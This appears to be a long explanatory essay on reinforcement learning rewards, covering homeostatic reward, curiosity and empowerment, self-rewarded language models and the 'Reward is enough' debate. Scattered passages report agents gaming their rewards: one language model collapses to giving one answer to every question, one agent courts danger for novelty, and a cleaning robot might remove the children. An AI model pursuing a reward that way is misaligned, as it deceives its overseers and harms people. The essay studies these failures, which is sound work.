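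With n = m = 1, the meal also gives a reward of 3 at level 7, even though the animal is less hungry there than at level 4, so Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the reward is 36 − 9 = 27 at level 4 but only 9 − 0 = 9 at level 7. If the animal at level 7 is also 6 units short of water, the meal reduces its drive only from about 37.1 to 36, a reward of 1.1. This fits the observation that one strong need tends to suppress interest in others.

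Keramati and Gutkin proved that collecting reward and keeping the body stable then amount to the same objective. For any path that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start. D₀ is fixed, so when γ is below 1 the path with the most reward is also the one with the least drive. Suppose an animal starts with a drive of 6 and γ is 0.9. If it eats straight away and its drive goes to 3 and then 0, it earns 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. If it first lets its drive rise to 9 before bringing it down to 3 and then 0, it earns −3 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.83. Without discounting, both paths would earn exactly 6, because the animal gets back everything it lost by going hungry. The agent would then have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour, so on this theory animals need to discount future rewards in order to stay healthy.

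The theory also explains how animals can act before a need arises, which was a problem for Hull. When researchers gave rats daily injections of alcohol after a warning cue, the drop in body temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learned the same response because it reduced the total deviation from the set point, even though the agent was not yet cold when it began to warm itself.

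Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal estimates K, the effect of a meal on its body, from taste and smell because it cannot wait for digestion. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that put the same amount directly into the stomach. The estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. The proof holds only if the estimates are right on average. When Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus for very tasty food, their simulated agents kept eating past the set point.

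They acknowledge that bodily stability cannot explain everything. Parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young, and novelty and company are rewarding although neither has a known set point. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. An evolved reward can explain such cases, as it did with the empty boxes, because anything that helped earlier generations can become rewarding.

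### Machines with bodies at risk

Researchers have since applied the theory to particular appetites. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses it to explain why the taste of salt affects dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning, differently depending on whether the animal needs sodium. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) combines it with deep neural networks to model eating over longer periods. Such work can show that a reward based on need is enough to reproduce some animal behaviour, but the simulated need is a variable in a program, and the computer is unaffected if it reaches zero.

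In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observed that definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leave open whose goals these are. They proposed building a robot with a body that can be harmed and the overriding goal of keeping that body in working order. Soft materials with sensors throughout would let the robot detect degrees of pressure, stretching and damage. Man and Damasio thought that these signals could play a role like that of feelings, by indicating how well the robot was doing.

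With Hartmut Neven, they tested a modest version of this idea in software in *Need is All You Need* (2022). A neural network classified images, and the things it classified could raise or lower its learning rate, so its decisions affected its ability to keep learning. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the correct labels changed over time, and its advantage was greatest when they changed fastest. This suggests that vulnerability can be useful, though a learning rate is very different from a body.

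In all these designs, a person still chooses what counts as a need. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that evolution determines an animal's set points, but they chose the numbers in their simulations themselves. Froese and Ziemke's objection that a designer could reverse an installed value system therefore applies here too. If a designer chose a battery set point of zero, Keramati and Gutkin's formula would reward a robot for draining its battery, even if the robot fell apart without power.

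## Curiosity and empowerment as rewards the agent computes, from 1991

Animals often explore when no bodily need seems to drive them. To get similar behaviour from machines, researchers give an agent an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own learning, its predictions or the options open to it rather than from success at an outside task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published early versions of such rewards in 1990 and 1991. By then, psychologists had been arguing for sixty years over an experiment in which rats learned a maze for no obvious reward.

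### Rats in a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. The first group found food at the end every time, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards.

The rats that always got food made steadily fewer wrong turns, while those that never got food improved only a little over 17 days (Macmillan, *Latent Learning*, textbook figure). For ten days the third group performed much like the rats that never got food. But on day 12, after a single trial with food, it did as well as the group that had always been fed (Macmillan, *Latent learning of a maze*, figure). Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, adds that it later did better than that group. One meal could hardly have taught the rats a series of turns, so they must have learned most of the layout beforehand.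 Tolman called this latent learning and concluded that animals can learn without reward, though reward affects whether they show what they know.

Others think there was a reward that the experimenters did not supply. *Tell me why*, a 2024 review of memory research, treats getting out of the maze as a small reward, which would fit the slight improvement among the rats that were never fed there. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted as an error the claim that the experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. But anyone can propose a hidden reward after seeing the result. Such a reward explains the result only if we can say what it is and when it should run out.

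We still have to explain how the rats' knowledge of the maze improved and why they walked around in it. Learning the maze doesn't require a reward. A learner can predict which place comes after each turn and correct the prediction when it is wrong. One way to store such predictions is the successor representation, which records how often the agent expects to visit each place, with later visits discounted. Suppose a rat has learned that it reaches the goal box two steps after a certain corner. With γ = 0.9, it expects 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 discounted visits to the box. If it then finds food worth 1 there, the corner's value becomes 0.81 without any more trials.

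These predictions depend on how the rat was moving when it formed them. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies this idea to an experiment by Karn and Munn, in which the kind of experience rats had before any food appeared significantly affected how they learned afterwards.

That leaves the question of why a rat would explore an empty maze at all, and curiosity as an internal reward is one answer.

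### Rewarding surprise

Schmidhuber's agents have a world model, a component that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. In his 1990 version, the reward was proportional to the model's prediction error:

reward = size of (what happened − what the model predicted)

An agent with this reward seeks situations that its model gets wrong. As the model learns from them, the error shrinks and so does the reward. The agent gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and moves on to something it can't yet predict. The same action in the same place can earn a large reward on the first visit and none on the fiftieth, so the reward is not Markov unless the state includes what the agent has learned.

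Predicting raw images is a poor way to do this, because most of what changes in an image doesn't matter. Deepak Pathak and colleagues dealt with the problem in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). They trained a network to look at two successive observations and work out which action the agent had taken between them. To do this, the network has to pick out features that the agent's actions affect, and it has no reason to keep track of, say, leaves blowing in the wind. The reward is the error in predicting those features:

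reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next observation, φ(s′) is the list of features the network extracts from it, φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale. The squared double bars mean that the agent squares the error in each feature and adds the results. An agent with only this reward got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* In a maze built from the game *Doom*, Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the screen with random noise. Their agent still found its goal, but an agent that predicted raw pixels did badly.

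### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching something random, because its predictions will stay wrong however long it watches. The standard example is a television showing static, which is never the same twice, so a curious agent keeps getting rewarded for sitting in front of it.

Pathak's features help only when the agent has no influence over the noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random picture. The agent took far longer to find the way out.

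Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, had already described the problem and proposed a fix, which was to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions. A second network, C, estimates how large the model's error is likely to be in the current situation. The agent's reward is

r(t) = r_ext(t) + Δo_C(t)

where r_ext is any reward from an outside task and Δo_C is the change in C's estimate. When C outputs expected error, the change is the estimate before the latest observation minus the estimate after it. If the expected error falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the agent gets +0.1. If it rises, the reward is negative.

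For example, suppose an agent can either play with a machine whose behaviour it can learn or watch a fair coin being tossed. Its error in predicting the machine halves with each visit. It already makes the best possible prediction for the coin, which is 0.5 counting tails as 0 and heads as 1, so its squared error there is always 0.25.

| Visit | Error on the machine | Improvement on the machine | Error on the coin | Improvement on the coin |
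|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |

By the fourth visit, an agent rewarded for error earns more from the coin than from the machine, and from then on has no reason to return to the machine. An agent rewarded for improvement never earns anything from the coin.

Schmidhuber tested this in a simulated world of 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The curious agent's model reduced its error on the predictable reactions up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The agent soon found the states where its model could still improve and concentrated on them, while the random explorer spent much of its time in states where there was nothing to learn. The world was tiny and random exploration is a weak baseline, but the result shows the mechanism working as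 intended.

A reward for improvement has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's reward for relief of a need, with prediction error in place of drive. The agent therefore can't gain net reward by forgetting something and learning it again. In a small world that never changes, the reward eventually runs out.

### Learning progress in a robot

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner brought the idea to a physical robot in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). They called the quantity learning progress:

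learning progress = average error a while ago − average error recently

If a robot compared its errors across different activities, such as biting a toy and turning its head, it would seem to make enormous progress just by switching from a hard activity to an easy one. So Oudeyer and colleagues had the robot divide its experience into regions of similar situations and measure progress separately in each. It then mostly chose actions from the region where its error was falling fastest.

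The robot was a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat, with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. It began by moving more or less at random. Later it concentrated on one kind of movement at a time, and eventually it was biting the first toy and hitting the second. This order, which nobody had programmed, came about because the robot stopped making progress on the easy things and began making progress on the harder ones.

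Learning progress is harder to measure than error, because one attempt can show that a prediction was wrong, but it takes many to tell whether predictions are improving. If the robot averages over too few attempts, a lucky run looks like progress and can draw it back to the television, while averaging over too many makes it slow to detect that it has stopped learning. Dividing experience into sensible regions is also much harder when the observations are images from a video game.

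### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues used a method that is far easier to run on a large scale. They start with a neural network f whose weights are random and never change. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers, and the reward is its error:

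reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network learns to reproduce f on observations like those it has trained on but does badly on unfamiliar ones, so a large error indicates that the agent is seeing something new. Because the network predicts f's fixed output for each picture rather than the future, a fair coin stops being interesting once both faces are familiar. A television with an endless supply of new pictures could still hold the agent's attention for a long time.

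Burda and colleagues tried the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player has to get past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull before scoring anything. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent had scored zero on it. Their agent, rewarded for novelty as well as for the game's own score, averaged 8,152 points, against about 4,750 for an average human player. The result was a landmark at the time, but by 2021 a system called Go-Explore, which records promising places and returns to them before exploring further, was scoring more than 40,000.

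Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it also behaved in a way its designers hadn't intended, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or passing in and out of laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggested that situations close to death stay novel because an agent rarely survives in them for long. A reward for novelty gives an agent no reason to avoid danger and can favour it.

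### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different sort of intrinsic reward in 2005, in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. Empowerment is the amount of influence an agent has over what it will later sense. They defined it using channel capacity, a measure that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced for telephone lines and other communication channels. Here the agent's actions are the message sent, and its later sensations are the message received:

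empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, or sequence of actions, that the agent takes from state s, and S′ is what it senses afterwards. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits of information S′ provides about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

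Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and can sense which square it is on. In the open, the five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Beside a wall, one of the moves fails and has the same result as staying put, so there are four outcomes and 2 bits. In a corner there are three outcomes, giving log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With two actions in a row, the agent can reach 13 squares from the open (3.70 bits) but only 6 from the corner (2.58 bits). An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner and head for open ground, without being given a separate reward for doing so.

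Looking further ahead takes much more computation. Ten moves allow 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million, and an exhaustive program would have to try them all for every square it considered. Researchers who use empowerment in larger worlds have to approximate it.

Static does not increase an agent's empowerment. If every button on a remote control brings up a random picture, the picture does not depend on which button the agent pressed, so the buttons contribute 0 bits. But if the television works and has 100 channels, each showing its own fixed picture, the agent can bring about 100 outcomes with one press, which is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. That is nearly three times what it gets from standing in an open field, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would do best to stay near the remote.

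Empowerment measures what an agent could do and gives no credit for doing it. Suppose there is food at the end of a narrow corridor. At the dead end the agent can only stay or go back, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and an agent that looks one step ahead will avoid the place. If starvation would leave it unable to move, it would have only one possible outcome, or log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so an agent that could see that far ahead would go in, eat and come out again. In this way, empowerment can produce something like self-preservation. But every commitment that closes off more options than it opens will lower the reward, even if making that commitment was the purpose of having the options. A designer who wants the agent to do a particular task has to add a reward for that task and choose how to weight the two rewards.

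### Agents that set their own goals

Rewards for novelty and progress encourage general curiosity, but people are often curious about one particular thing, such as who committed the murder in a novel. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, argue that work on machine curiosity has mostly neglected this. Specific curiosity aims at a known unknown and stops when the person finds the answer. The reader doesn't reread the last chapter, but may well pick up another novel. Ady and colleagues built a small grid-world agent along these lines. Certain locations made it curious about a target elsewhere, and it went straight to that target. Over time it also learned to prefer the locations that made it curious.

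Other agents practise reaching goals that they take from their own experience. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an agent that, after missing its goal, treated the state it had reached as the goal. In one test, the agent had to turn a row of random bits into a target row by flipping one bit at a time, with no sign of success until every bit matched. An ordinary learner could not manage more than 13 bits, because it almost never hit the target by accident and so had nothing to learn from. Replacing the goal afterwards turned every attempt into a success the agent could learn from, and it managed 50 bits.

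Learning progress can also guide an agent's choice among many possible goals. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), by Loris Gaven and colleagues, a language model playing a text-based game predicted how much progress it would make on each of thousands of goals stated in words. The model could use similarities between goals to estimate its progress on ones it had never tried. Of the methods the researchers compared, only this one let the agent master the whole set of goals as the set kept changing.

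### Intrinsic rewards for language models

Andrew Zhao and colleagues went further in *Absolute Zero* (2025), where one language model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. A Python interpreter checks the solutions. The reward for inventing a puzzle depends on how often the model manages to solve it:

reward for a puzzle = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1

A puzzle earns 0.75 if the model solves it once in four attempts, and nothing if it is impossible or the model always solves it. After training without any problems written by people, a model with 7 billion parameters scored an average of 15.2 points higher on mathematics benchmarks, although its puzzles were all about code.

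This formula rewards current difficulty rather than progress over time, so in principle it has the same problem as the television example. A puzzle that depended on a dice roll might keep a success rate of one in six and earn a reward of 0.83 forever. Zhao and colleagues excluded such puzzles by accepting only programs that give the same output every time.

Some researchers have left out the outside check. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for its own confidence, measured by how far its probabilities for the next word were from an even spread over all words. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. It did about as well on mathematics as a model rewarded for correct answers. Its score on a programming benchmark rose by about 65%, while the other model's score did not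 improve.

These results are hard to reconcile with the statement in Rafiee and Sutton's *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. A model's confidence evidently carries some information about whether it is right. But this works only while confidence and correctness are correlated, and training on confidence alone can weaken that correlation. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found this problem in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), when they rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model at first improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. With longer training its performance collapsed, because it had learned to give the same answer to every question, which guarantees perfect agreement.

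Curiosity is safer as a supplement to another reward. In *CDE* (2025), Runpeng Dai and colleagues kept the reward for correct answers and added two bonuses, one for responses to which the model assigned low probability and one for situations where its value estimates disagreed. The bonuses raised scores by about 3 points on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

### Whose reward it is

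An agent computes its intrinsic rewards from its own experience, and people sometimes call these rewards self-generated. Two copies of a curious robot in different houses would soon find different things rewarding, and their designer could not list those things in advance. But the designer wrote the formula for the reward, so Froese and Ziemke's objection to installed value systems applies to learning progress and empowerment as much as to points for food.

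Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, admits that a formal distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is "elusive". Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when someone acts for a prize or a salary, and intrinsic when they act because they enjoy the activity. Barto argues that reinforcement learning has room for both, though it seems to allow only the first because the reward always comes from the environment. He counts the part of an animal's nervous system that issues the reward as part of that environment. The signal that makes an animal come back for more food, for example, comes from its brain. By that standard an animal's reward signals are all internal, whether they respond to food or to novelty, and the learning process treats them alike. So we can't tell from where the reward is computed whether the goal is the agent's own.

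Rafiee and Sutton ask separately whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria for success come from the agent. They think reinforcement learning achieves the first to a significant degree, and that intrinsic motivation and goal discovery make the criteria less rigidly fixed in advance. But criteria that arise from the agent's own organisation, as enactivists require, remain "unrealized". This assessment is notable because Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis.

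*Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Hadfi, 2018) set out to compare the two traditions and ran into the same difficulty. It tested an enactive learner and a standard reinforcement learner separately in a maze, where 20 units of food were added every 200 time steps. The standard learner got +5 for reaching food and −9 for hitting an obstacle. The enactive learner got no reward for food and had no direct access to the state of the maze. Each of its own interactions had a fixed value: +10 for a successful step forward, −1 for a failed one and −0.3 for a turn. It recorded which interactions tended to follow each other, and chose the next one by multiplying each interaction's value by the probability that it would occur. A step with a nine-in-ten chance of success would score 9, so the agent tended to keep walking wherever it predicted a clear path.

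With the shortest foresight, the enactive learner gained between 50 and 60, against about 20 for the standard learner. Its performance fell as Hadfi let it plan longer sequences, because these took a long time to try out and learn, and the agent got stuck in poor areas. Choosing at random half the time helped. The two learners' results are also not fully comparable, because foresight meant the length of a sequence for the enactive learner and the distance it could see for the standard one.

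The values that Hadfi calls intrinsic to the enactive learner are constants he set by hand, and they don't depend on anything the agent has learned. The agent collected food because its values favoured walking, and it came across food as it walked. He describes programming such an agent as finding the motivational values that will "reproduce the desired behaviours", and the programmer decides which behaviours are desired.

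## What "Reward is enough" claimed in 2021, and whether it explains intelligence

Hadfi had to choose his agent's values to suit the behaviour he wanted. Silver and colleagues proposed that intelligence doesn't require such a choice. They argued that almost any reward, even a point for each round pebble, would produce intelligence if the agent had to earn it in a world as complicated as ours.

"Reward is enough" argued against the habit in AI research of giving each ability its own goal. Researchers trained vision systems to label objects and language systems to parse sentences or judge whether a review was favourable. They treated social intelligence as the search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They made good progress on each of these problems but had no agreed way of combining the results into one agent.

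### The hypothesis and the conjecture

*Reward is enough* contains a hypothesis about what intelligence is for and a conjecture about how to build it.

According to the hypothesis, intelligence and its abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. On this view, an agent has memory or language because these help it get more reward. The hypothesis leaves open whether such abilities came from evolution, a programmer, or the agent's own learning.

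Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise reward will develop general intelligence if its environment is rich enough. They reason that an agent able to keep increasing its cumulative reward must eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly requires.

The hypothesis could be right even if the conjecture is wrong. Suppose a kitchen robot would need ten million years of trial and error to learn to follow a conversation. Language would still help it keep the kitchen clean, but nobody could produce a talking robot this way in practice. In the AIhub interview, the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked Sutton whether the paper should have covered how agents build models of the world. Sutton said that it couldn't, because reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". That is more cautious than the paper's abstract, where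 he and his co-authors suggest that powerful reinforcement learners could be a solution to artificial general intelligence.

### A squirrel, a kitchen robot and a pile of pebbles

To keep its hunger down all year, a squirrel needs to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also needs to mislead other animals about those places so that they don't steal the nuts. Silver and colleagues think this single goal explains why the squirrel has each ability, and that a separate goal for each ability would not. For example, a program trained on labelled photographs can tell crocodiles from logs, but its training goal doesn't explain why that ability is useful. An animal that swims in the river needs the ability to avoid being eaten.

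"Reward is enough" describes a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness, perhaps by a person who inspects the room now and then. The robot has to see dirty utensils through clutter and glare. It also listens for signs of the next mess, and could learn to persuade the children to make less mess.

Silver and colleagues argue that the choice of reward matters little, because many different rewards in the same world would call for much the same abilities. Their example is an agent that gets a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. At first it needs only to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it would have to find the right beaches and learn how the tides move the stones. To collect a great many, it might need to drive vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry rock and shape new pebbles, or found a company.

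This example depends on taking "maximise" literally. Suppose the agent can collect 200 pebbles a day by walking along the beach, or spend a year collecting none while it sets up a quarry that then produces 10,000 a day. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the beach is worth 200 ÷ 0.01 = 20,000 and the quarry about 25,500, so the agent should build the quarry. With a factor of 0.98, the beach is worth 10,000 and the quarry only about 314, so an agent with the same reward in the same world would stay on the beach and never learn to quarry. Even if intelligence doesn't depend much on the choice of reward, it may be quite sensitive to how far ahead the agent looks.

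The agent also has to discover that it can obtain the reward. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a bird rewarded only for eating caught fewer worms than one that moved at random, even though its world had just three corridors.

### Abilities that used to have their own goals

Most of the paper goes through abilities one at a time and asks what each would look like if it served a single reward.

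Perception systems are usually trained to make as few mistakes as possible on labelled examples. Suppose one in ten floating shapes is a crocodile and the rest are logs. A program that always answers "log" is right nine times out of ten, but a swimmer who relied on it would soon be killed. Silver and colleagues point out that how much a mistake matters depends on what the agent is doing, such as whether it is walking or swimming. Looking can also interrupt other activity, as when an animal stops what it is doing to turn its head and check for predators. And perception often involves action, as when we feel for keys in a pocket. An agent that maximises reward has to take all this into account, but training on a fixed set of pictures leaves it out.

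Silver and colleagues treat social intelligence the same way, with other agents as part of the environment. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But if your opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, you can always play paper and win half the games while losing a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a game. A reward-maximiser would exploit this, and would go back to mixing its moves if the opponent caught on. Silver and colleagues expect bluffing and hiding information to arise for similar reasons.

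The philosopher Patricia Churchland told TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) that she tended to see the paper as a milestone, but she thought its account of social life relied too much on personal gain. Mammals and birds put themselves in great danger for their young because they are attached to them. She suggested extending the reward to "me-and-mine". This repair may be too easy, because a theory that can explain both selfishness and sacrifice by adjusting the reward may not rule out much.

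Language was the hardest case to argue in 2021, because models trained only to predict text were already doing well. Silver and colleagues acknowledged this but doubted that prediction would be enough. They argued that what people say depends on what is happening around them, as when two people carry an awkward piece of furniture. It also affects what happens next, so a salesperson learns to choose words that sell. New situations, such as an unfamiliar disease, can call for language that no existing collection of text contains. They concluded that language "in its full richness" arises from the pursuit of reward, since an agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids harm and one that can negotiate for food eats more.

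Silver and colleagues allow for innate knowledge, which evolution supplies to animals and designers supply to machines. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. The researchers think learning matters more in richer environments, because the number of things an agent might need to know outgrows what it could store from the start. A child, for example, might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might later go blind or live through a war.

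Researchers often define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in different contexts, and test for it with a large set of separate tasks. Silver and colleagues propose that maximizing one reward in one complex environment would be enough to produce it, because a single life there would be varied enough to require it. A fruit-eating animal, for example, meets new trees, injuries and droughts without anyone telling it that a new task has started. To stay fed, it has to forage, fight and flee, and apply what it learned in one situation to the next.

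### The evidence offered

Most of the evidence comes from AlphaZero. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shapes, local tactics and endgames, with a separate method for each. AlphaZero, which learned only from wins and losses, found new openings, made surprising shapes that suited the whole board, and played safe when it was ahead. Nobody had to join these skills together. In chess, the same algorithm learned about king safety and piece mobility. Silver and colleagues also cite agents that learned to recognise objects and find their way around in Atari games, and robots that learned to separate objects, track moving ones and adjust their grip when rewarded for successful grasps.

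These cases show that one simple reward can produce several abilities that nobody rewarded separately. But each ability is specific to the game or task that produced it, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are far narrower than the environments of animals. They conjecture that what holds for king safety in chess also holds for conversation, but the paper contains no experiment testing this.

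"Reward is enough" also gives no guarantee of sample efficiency, which is how much experience an agent needs to learn. In some environments, any agent that learns by trial and error would take too long. Suppose a panel of 20 switches gives a reward for only one setting. There are 2²⁰ settings, about a million, so an agent that tries one a second would need 12 days to try them all. With 40 switches, it would need about 35,000 years. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat told TechTalks that trial and error might be enough if there were no time constraints, but that otherwise it resembles the monkeys who will eventually type any given text.

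Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than its reward, such as by predicting what it will see next or by watching others. In the switch example, an agent that saw someone open the panel could copy the setting at once. This makes the conjecture more plausible, but it also means much of the learning comes from signals other than the reward.

The conjecture is also hard to test because a failure can't count against it without some independent measure of how rich the environment is and how powerful the algorithm is. McGill University course slides based on the paper by Silver and colleagues describe the natural world as rich enough but most environments used in reinforcement learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough". A defender can therefore blame the simulation when an agent fails in one, or say the algorithm wasn't powerful enough when a robot fails in a real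 kitchen.

### Why other methods were supposed to fall short

Silver and colleagues considered several rivals to their hypothesis, including prediction, and objected that an agent can't decide what to do from predictions alone. With a perfect weather forecast, for example, it would know that it will rain but not whether to stay at home. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) prefers definitions of intelligence based on prediction to those based on reward, but similarly thinks the prediction-based ones don't explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefit. He therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions to his definition.

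"Reward is enough" made a related objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that organisms act to minimise surprise. Such a principle might produce several natural abilities, but a designer couldn't direct it at whatever goal they chose. For example, a chess program needs to win, which is a different aim from avoiding surprise.

Experiments are unlikely to overturn the point that a forecast isn't a decision, but they can test how much has to be added to a forecast to get sensible action. If a system predicts what an expert would do next, and a simple program carries out the prediction, the combination might be quite capable without any reward.

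Their objections to supervised learning and to stored data make clearer predictions. They argued that supervised learning from human examples would be limited to human goals and mostly to behaviour people already know. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. Researchers could test this by training a system only on recorded behaviour, giving it problems the records don't solve, and measuring how much it improves with a period of trial and error. Work on language models since 2022 has allowed such comparisons.

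"Reward is enough" counts reproductive success as one possible reward, so evolution is hardly a rival explanation. The paper adds that machines may have other goals and may use methods other than mutation and the recombination of genes. Experiments can compare these methods. In Ackley and Littman's experiment, for example, learners outlasted populations that could only evolve. Testing whether evolution could ever produce a given ability would be harder, because the ability might take a billion years to appear.

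### Whether the claim is too vague to fail

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Roitblat called the 2021 claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He argued that Silver and his co-authors define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that ability by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. He compared this reasoning to that of the student in Molière's play who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue.

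He also thought the hypothesis resembled a way of reasoning that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had attacked in 1979. They argued that biologists too readily assume that every feature of an organism has a purpose. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between its arches. The spandrels hold mosaics, but the architect didn't choose arches to make room for them. Some abilities may likewise be side effects of others, in which case looking for the reward behind them would be a mistake.

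Sutton gave Roitblat's charge some support in the AIhub interview by saying that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Hanson then brought up people who write, sing or dance, for whom the rewards "seem non-existent". He also described experiments from the 1970s in which animals that had been pressing a lever for food ignored a free bowl of it and kept pressing. Sutton answered that we don't know what our rewards are, and that they probably include intrinsic ones such as understanding the world.

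That may well be true, but it means that some reward can explain whatever a rat does. If the rat ignores the free food, we can say that it finds work rewarding, and if it eats the free food, we can say that it finds food rewarding. Chen counts testability as one sign that a definition of intelligence may be fruitful, and an explanation that fits every outcome does badly by that standard.

Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this when they set aside rewards chosen to induce one behaviour, such as a reward for grammatical sentences. They claim that many abilities arise from one simple reward that nobody chose with those abilities in mind. This version isn't circular, because collecting as many pebbles as possible is different from holding a conversation, and it is a real question whether an agent that does the first will learn to do the second.

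The claim could also turn out to be false. Suppose researchers reward an agent only for collecting pebbles and put it among people who know where the pebbles are. They first test whether understanding speech helps by giving some agents a device that translates speech into a map, and find that these agents collect more. If agents without the device become excellent collectors but never learn to understand a word, that would be evidence against the claim. Without the first test, a defender could always say that understanding speech was no help in that environment.

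So Roitblat's charge applies to explanations that work backwards from behaviour to a reward. That includes the squirrel example, where Silver and colleagues chose hunger as the reward to fit what we already know squirrels can do. The charge doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because its designers fixed the reward before anyone knew how it would play.

Roitblat's separate objection to AlphaZero was that reward can only select from what an agent can already do. A mouse put in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Skinner's pigeons were easy to train partly because pigeons will peck at a lit key in a dark box even without a reward. Similarly, AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way of searching through possible moves, and a network that assigns a probability to each move in a given position. It could not select an action outside the game, such as throwing the board on the floor.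 He concluded that most of the intelligence lay in how people had set up the problem, and that a general intelligence would have to set up problems for itself.

Silver and colleagues weren't assuming a blank slate, as their example of the gazelle's innate knowledge shows. DeepMind had also removed one of the supports that Roitblat listed. Its program MuZero, published in 2020, matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi while planning with a learned model of the game instead of rules supplied by its designers. But it still had a designed search and a fixed set of moves. Roitblat is right that "reward is enough" can't mean reward and nothing else. "Interaction + Goals are enough" appears as a possibly better title in the McGill slides based on Silver and colleagues, and one might add a learner good enough to use them.

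### Behaviourism and economic man

Glukhov first objected to the kitchen robot example, in which Silver and colleagues wrote that behaviour which maximises cleanliness "must" yield perception, language and social skill. He replied that it could also yield a robot that gets rid of the utensils, pets, children and parents so that the kitchen stays clean forever. To prevent this, a person has to impose constraints and revise them whenever the family gets a new pet or has a child.

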